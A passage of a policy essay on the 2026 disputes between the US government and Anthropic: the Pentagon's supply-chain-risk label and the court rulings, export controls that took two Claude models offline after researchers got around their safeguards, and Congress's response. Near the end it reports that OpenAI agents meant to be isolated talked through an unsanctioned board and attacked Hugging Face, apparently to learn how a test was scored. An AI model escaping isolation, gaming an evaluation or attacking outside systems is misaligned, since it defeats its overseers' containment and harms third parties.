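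Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product, but it has no special authority on what the law should allow. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

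The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

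Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This went far beyond ending a contract, because it would have barred a defence supplier from using Claude even to run its payroll.

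OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the deal reflected its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI would rely partly on a technical safety layer, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". If that layer can block a request, OpenAI has more practical power over a military user than Anthropic had, because the limits on Claude in military systems were purely contractual and Anthropic could not see how the department used the model.

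On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against the company, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's new Mythos model. Some officials were punishing the company while others, and sometimes the same ones, were trying to do business with it, which fits Allison's bargaining model better than the picture of a government with one purpose.

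### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws at issue to go to a single court in Washington. Both laws let an agency keep a risky supplier out of sensitive computer systems, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 (enacted in 2010) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
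| Broadest kind of conduct | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice the law requires | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, but later if the need is urgent |
| Where a company can sue | Ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252 on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures, and that section 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to make contractors boycott the company. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated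 against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The evidence for the designation was thin. Michael wrote his four-page memo after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it he warned of "backdoors", but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining issue was trust, and Michael had linked the loss of trust to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

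The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended heavily on the meaning of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, even for good reasons.

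The wording of the laws therefore explains much of the difference between the rulings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The timing of notice also mattered. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, let it respond, and refused in June to reconsider. The majority considered any earlier failure to give notice harmless as a result. Lin, however, thought the Constitution entitled the company to a hearing before the punishment.

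But the wording of the laws can't explain the disagreement about free speech. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that Hegseth had acted because the company rejected a contract term. Lin thought the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment, since the department had accepted the same limits for two years and began discussing a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. She was also reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, not just the designation, and both men had announced those measures in posts that attacked the company's ideology. Lin's account seems more convincing for the boycott, which did nothing to make Claude more dependable for the military. The evidence is more mixed on whether Hegseth would have excluded Claude from the Pentagon's own systems even without the company's advocacy.

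On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

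### Can an army depend on a supplier that may refuse?

The government's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around software has to know it will work, which is true even if Anthropic isn't hostile. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's concern about "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The Pentagon saw no reason to let an AI company approve each mission when an aircraft manufacturer can't.

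The worry had some basis. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but no general would want to make that call during a battle. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use, and Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

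Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering. A model doesn't change after Anthropic delivers it to the military, and the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The majority answered that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions trained by Anthropic. The same is true of every AI supplier. The Pentagon can avoid the problem only by training its own models, which is an argument for a government project.

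There is also an argument from democracy, since nobody elected Amodei. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "the President and the Secretary of War" must decide how to balance the risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. If the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it, and a statute would bind every supplier, including those that have not sought such limits.

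These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but weaker reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had written section 4713 to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. Bot Mutiny reported her warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Henderson was appointed by the Republican president George H. W. Bush, so the judges did not split simply along party lines.

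Her warning matters for safety because the label makes refusing the government more damaging. A company that refuses a contract normally loses only that contract. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the government's actions. Few companies could afford such a loss, so a government with this power can impose its terms on the industry without owning any of it.

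### What the dispute implies for a government project

The Pentagon does share one goal with AI safety researchers. In his memo, Michael worried that a model might contain hidden biases or drift away from its intended behaviour, and alignment researchers worry about much the same thing. Armies want weapons they can control, so a government-run project would have a strong motive to work on control, at least where it could see that control was failing.

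AI that obeys the government can still be dangerous if the government misuses it. Anthropic limited surveillance uses to prevent that kind of misuse, but the Pentagon would not accept such a limit from a supplier. The refusal shows that officials wanted to be the only judges of what was safe enough. It doesn't prove that they planned to spy on Americans, since they said they wanted only lawful uses. The Pentagon also had its own policy on testing and approving autonomous weapons. In a government project, officials would be the only judges of safety, and the people who disagreed would work for them.

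The dispute is also evidence against the assumption that soft nationalisation would make AI safer. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their safety tests, and Hegseth later threatened to use the same law to remove Anthropic's safety limits. Planners who want the government to have emergency powers over AI developers should expect later officials to use those powers for other purposes.

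Aschenbrenner's argument about legitimacy relies partly on the constitutional checks on a president. The courts did check the government in this dispute, but unevenly. Lin stopped the boycott in under three weeks. In Washington, the court refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing "an active military conflict", and the designation stayed in force for the 200 days between Anthropic's petition and the ruling. If AI were advancing quickly, the important decisions might be made before a court could rule on them. And although a court can protect a company from being punished for its views, neither court could have made the Pentagon keep Anthropic's limits.

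Courts would probably do less to restrain a government project. Anthropic had a contract to defend, money for lawyers and a public voice. Researchers inside a secret project would have little of this, and the Constitution would protect their speech less, so one who went to the newspapers would have a much harder case. As Lin explained, the government may restrict its employees' speech more than the general public's, and courts have extended this rule to contractors when the government acts as a customer. She held that the rule did not fit a government-wide punishment, and that Anthropic would have won even under it.

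One dispute isn't enough evidence to tell whether a government project would be safe. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, including the first year of Trump's second term, and that changed with a new contracting policy and a quarrel between a few people. Another administration might have kept the limits or ended the contract quietly. The dispute was also about how to use a finished model, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would delay a dangerous training run.

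Older government projects have mixed safety records. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s with an excellent safety record, under engineers who had the authority to insist on safety. At Hanford, the government's plutonium plant in Washington State, officials deliberately released radioactive iodine in 1949 to test methods of detecting Soviet plants, and the public did not learn of it until 1986. Both projects involved secrecy and had a military purpose, but the Navy's crews lived beside their reactors, while the people downwind of Hanford had no say. A government AI project would put most of its risk on people outside it, so Hanford is the more worrying comparison.

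A government project would also probably outlast the president who started it, so even if its founders wrote good rules, they could not choose who would apply them.

### Supervising AI companies like banks

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and later joined a brief supporting Anthropic, has suggested bank-style supervision as an alternative to government control. Banks are private, but governments supervise them because they can endanger the public. In the United States, examiners work more or less permanently inside the largest banks. They read internal documents, question managers and privately order them to fix problems, but they don't run the banks or choose their customers.

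Supervising AI companies in this way would address some of the reasons people give for nationalisation. Examiners inside a frontier developer could check its security against spies and learn about a dangerous model before its release, even if the company was using it only internally. The government would get early warning without owning the technology, and there would still be several companies that could resist a bad order. But supervision would not end the race between them or give the military a supplier that never refused.

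Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff had not pushed hard enough. An insurance fund can repay a failed bank's depositors, but no such fund could reverse the release of a dangerous AI model.

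The system also allows the kind of pressure Hegseth used. Examiners have wide discretion and do much of their work in private, so a company may comply with an improper request to avoid trouble elsewhere. One precedent Lin relied on came from financial supervision. In 2024 the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association proceed with its claim that the head of New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views on guns. New York has since put the same agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI developers under the RAISE Act.

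A law could reduce this risk by limiting examiners to named dangers, such as theft of model weights or loss of control, and by requiring them to record every instruction they give. It could also forbid them from passing on demands about a company's contracts or public statements. Such supervision needs skilled staff and some independence from the White House, and CAISI had little of either in 2026. Supervision still requires less than a government project does, because a company could challenge an improper order in court and keep operating while it waited for a ruling.

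## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

Letting a company keep operating while it challenges an order in court protects it from officials who misuse their power, but it would also let a dangerous model keep running. Many AI safety plans would therefore give government the power to stop a model at once. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch is an ambitious version of the idea. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export law to get two Claude models switched off within hours.

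### The procedure Anthropic had proposed

Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had published an essay arguing that government should have the legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his company's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

The details were in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for large developers whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. The rules would deal with four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer would test its models for these dangers and publish the results. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would examine the models and publish a review. A government agency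 would read both and could act in four situations:

1. The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was biased or unqualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

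Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. The agency might have to sue, with a fast track for imminent dangers, or it might impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get quick court review.

Another of these safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would be awkward in an emergency, because if government testers discovered a danger that the outside evaluator had missed, the agency would have to find some fault in the evaluation before it could act. Anthropic presented the safeguards as options and acknowledged there was much room for debate.

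### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who were to use it for defence.

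Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models worried him. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models.

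A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even a member of its own staff. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had turned both models off for everyone.

Lutnick allowed a partial return on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

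### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the bureau that polices chip exports, administers the detailed regulations.

BIS can make a new rule by publishing a draft and inviting comments, but it can act faster with an "is-informed" letter. BIS privately notifies a single company that certain exports now need a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. As Allison's organisational model would predict, the government used a routine it already had when no agency had one for recalling an AI model.

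Lutnick cited two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to an export control expert in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce had never used this power before. The second covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called this choice odd because Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to restrict the citizens of all foreign countries.

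Lutnick could apply the order to foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in California, that legally counts as an export to France. The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents. He applied the same reasoning to people using an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties for mistakes, so the company cut off Americans too.

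It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Fable's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and a user abroad only sends a question and receives an answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

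Commerce's best argument for treating a chatbot's answers as deemed exports may be that they can be used for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay explains that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers deemed exports.

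Rozenshtein found the government's theory more plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for an attack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support limiting dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to prove that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. Such suits are difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

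In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not required one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). This may be true of the letters in general, but it does not address the other power Lutnick cited. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick about that power. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) said that the statute required interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identified a technology as "emerging", and asked how he could bypass them.

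### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, made its fullest case in a post reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, which would give the public a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. He also said the controls had nothing to do with the dispute with the Pentagon. A senior official was harsher in an interview reported by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

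Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. It said the company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

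After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

The two sides agree that the weakness existed and that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked. Sacks called this a refusal, but it may have been 90 minutes of arguing about whether the weakness mattered. Anthropic has the better evidence on that question. It named the models it had compared, so others could repeat the tests, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The administration published no technical evidence. Still, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial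 interest in the result.

Kessler insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view correctly, it is hard to see which evaluation justified the order.

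The administration may have had a better reason than the one Sacks gave. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Worry about who was using Mythos abroad would explain why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and why he restricted Mythos when the weakness was in Fable. It is also a much more natural reason for an export control than a gap in a public chatbot's safeguards. But it would have justified removing some names from the list, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

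### The order compared with the proposal

| | Anthropic's proposal | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published tests and an outside evaluation | A spoken account of one weakness, with nothing published |
| Notice | A lawsuit, or a temporary restriction if danger is imminent | 90 minutes |
| Equal treatment | One standard for equally capable models | One company, though other models could do what alarmed officials |
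| Appeal | Fast court review | No procedure offered |
| Conditions for release | Correct the specific violation | Three general commitments, made public when the controls ended |

The order falls short of Anthropic's proposal on every point, but this compares a real decision with a procedure that has never been tried, which is the mistake Demsetz warned about. A real agency might be understaffed, and its lawsuits might be slow. The June events also expose a gap in the proposal. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so Amazon's researchers would not have qualified as independent evaluators. If they had found something seriously dangerous, the agency might have had no grounds to act until someone else confirmed it.

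It is fairer to compare the order with what the same officials could have done instead. Later in June, a request was enough to get OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although Axios reported that the company called such reviews unsustainable. That request might not have worked as well without the order to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for almost two years, so officials had good reason to try a few days of private discussion first.

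The terms of the settlement were also so vague that a company could hardly tell what would get its next model shut down. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented Legion, lists the three commitments Lutnick accepted. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, but he set out no criteria and gave no right to a hearing.

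Anthropic also trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Fable now refuses more harmless requests from programmers as a result. If weaker models could already do everything the technique allowed, users lost some of Fable's usefulness for very little added safety.

### Speed, arbitrariness and licensing

Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and both models were offline by Friday night. The government often takes years to write a rule, so this speed is impressive, and people who want an emergency brake on AI can take some encouragement from it.

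The speed depended, however, on Anthropic being an American company that runs its models on servers it controls, and on its obeying the order. An export order could not recall an open-weight model. Lutnick's order also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the two models or training better ones. If the danger had been a model escaping control inside the company, the order would have left that model running. It might even have made things worse. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could shut out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

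A government that can shut down AI models in an emergency also has to choose the right ones. Officials acted within a day, but the public evidence suggests that a much weaker model could reproduce the alarming behaviour of the one they chose.

That mismatch is the main argument that the order was arbitrary. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the people shaping AI policy faced few effective constraints. Critics also suspected revenge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But officials met Anthropic's technical staff almost every day and lifted the controls in under three weeks, which would be surprising if they wanted to ruin the company. There is strong evidence that the procedure was arbitrary but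 only suggestive evidence that the motive was revenge. An arbitrary procedure is enough of a problem for anyone planning to rely on this power, since officials with good motives could misuse it in the same way.

The order will probably matter most as a precedent for licensing. Lutnick required a licence for a model ten days after President Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing that ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that is-informed letters to chip companies have often come before public restrictions. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic, was still making a similar point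 in October (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

This is a strange kind of licensing because it lacks the safety standards of the 2023 proposals. After June 2026, a developer risked losing its market without knowing what it had to prove. Commerce could reduce this uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control with technical thresholds for all developers, using a category of the export rules meant for new technologies. A company could then at least tell whether the control covered its model, but the control would still be an export rule and would miss dangers that arise before a release.

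### Did safety warnings invite the order?

Some commentators thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, Gyges (2026) argued that the company had directly asked for it, quoting Amodei's essay as evidence. Sacks argued that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon in need of regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a hole in the safeguards as minor.

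This is a weak account of what Anthropic requested. Amodei had asked for a power that relied on outside assessment and included protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Lutnick's order had neither. thezvi compared the argument to treating a complaint that the house is cold as permission to burn it down. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes AI regulation, thought Anthropic had increased the pressure for regulation in Washington but still called the order outrageous.

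The claim that the warnings made coercion easier is harder to dismiss. Lutnick had to find an unacceptable risk that foreign intelligence services would use the models. Mayer Brown, which doubted much of his legal theory, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis. Much of what the public knew about those abilities came from Anthropic. A company that calls its own model dangerous gives officials evidence they would otherwise have to gather themselves.

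Staying quiet would probably not have protected Anthropic, though. The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers and could judge Mythos for itself. Britain's AI Security Institute had published its own alarming results on an earlier version in April. Jassy's warning covered every leading developer, and OpenAI also had to restrict a release that month. Anthropic's warnings may have affected which company the government targeted first and how it justified doing so, but the models' abilities would have attracted its attention anyway.

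The more lasting harm may be that other companies become less willing to report risks. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 rely on developers to describe their models' dangers honestly. If a frank report can lead to a shutdown on 90 minutes' notice, lawyers will advise companies to write vaguer ones. Outside testers may also become less willing to report what they find. Amazon acted responsibly in telling Anthropic about the weakness, but its employees were soon joking that their company had "snitched". The next tester may hesitate to tell anyone, and a less scrupulous rival might report a trivial flaw to get a competitor's model pulled. A clear standard for how serious a weakness must be would help with both problems. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the government has not said it will be bound by it.

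### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had tried to control software through export law before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, spent about three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad, though prosecutors never charged him. Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a version with weak encryption for export. Many Americans used the weak version because the strong one was harder to get. As with Fable, a rule aimed at foreigners also affected Americans, because sorting users by nationality was difficult.

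The controls eventually failed. Programmers abroad could write encryption software too, and anyone could copy it over the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a federal judge that the Constitution protected source code as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, although the court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

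Controls on AI models are less likely to collapse in the same way. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that people could download and copy earlier software, whereas many advanced models are services that users reach remotely. A single letter was enough to switch off Fable, which no official could have done to every copy of PGP. The free-speech argument is also weaker for a hosted model, since Bernstein wanted to publish code he had written and Anthropic keeps Fable's weights secret. The comparison with encryption software fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can copy them and foreign companies also make them. Kimi K2.7, from China, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's results.

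The politics were different too. The encryption rules were public and applied to the whole software industry, so companies had a common reason to fight them. They also had years to do it. Lutnick wrote privately to one company, whose competitors stood to gain customers while its best models were offline. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said nothing in public about the order, sat beside Trump at a G7 summit meeting in France on 17 June that Amodei also attended. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, negotiated instead of suing. Lutnick lifted the controls before any judge could rule on them, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no court decision to rely on.

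## Congress after the AI warnings of autumn 2026

When the Commerce Department used an export rule to stop two Claude models, no statute gave any federal agency a power designed for dangerous AI. By 6 December 2026 Congress had enacted no safety requirements for frontier models, although AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into another company's systems in July and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development in September. People in AI safety often expect a frightening incident like the first, or an unmistakable warning from experts like the second, to make Congress give an agency such a power.

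### Policy windows

Alarm may not be enough to make Congress act. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on nearly 250 interviews about federal health and transport policy, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that three things must coincide before a neglected idea becomes law. Officials must see a problem that they think government should solve. Someone must have a workable proposal ready, since there is little time to invent one in a crisis. And the politics must be favourable, which depends on the public mood, organised interests and who holds office. Kingdon called the period when advocates can join all three a policy window. It may close quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel they have already acted.

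President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department had wanted many of the act's surveillance powers for years, and few members of either party were willing to oppose them. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A proposal to require background checks on more gun buyers was also ready, and about nine in ten Americans supported it. The following April it got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

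Kingdon's theory is more useful if someone can name the missing condition before a failure, because it is easy to say after any failure that one of his conditions was missing. In September 2026, some reporters named it in advance.

### The break-in and the warnings

The July incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemingly mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

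That same week, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the break-out "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the bill was drafted before the break-out. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that its main authors, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had circulated a draft in early June. Kingdon would expect this order, in which the proposal exists before the problem it is later attached to. Even so, the House did not vote on the bill that summer.

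In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about their own products. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google then called for a slower pace. President Trump, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, blamed "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

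Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was milder but no more willing to legislate. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", proposed a summit with the companies, and argued that they could slow themselves down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) traced that argument to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The argument leaves out competition. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, which may be why the companies were asking for a rule that would bind them all.

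The Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described one camp seeking compromise with Republicans and another seeking sweeping rules. The September warnings made this disagreement more consequential but did not resolve it.

The warnings were also open to doubt, at least among people who distrusted the messengers. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw them as a ploy by the dominant companies to lock in favourable rules. Trump himself suggested the reverse, that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", in a post linked by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Some on the left suspected a financial motive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*,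 suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that finances could be the real reason they wanted to slow down. Experts who work for AI companies know the most about the danger but also have the most obvious stake in the response, so their warnings are easier to dismiss than a warning from, say, a public laboratory with no product to sell.

Still, some Republicans became more open to limits on AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of rules for frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said the warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that development must slow down. Michigan is a swing state, so Rogers presumably thinks this position will not lose him the election.

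### Five proposals and no vote

Congress had plenty of ideas. Its members had not gathered behind any one of them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision |
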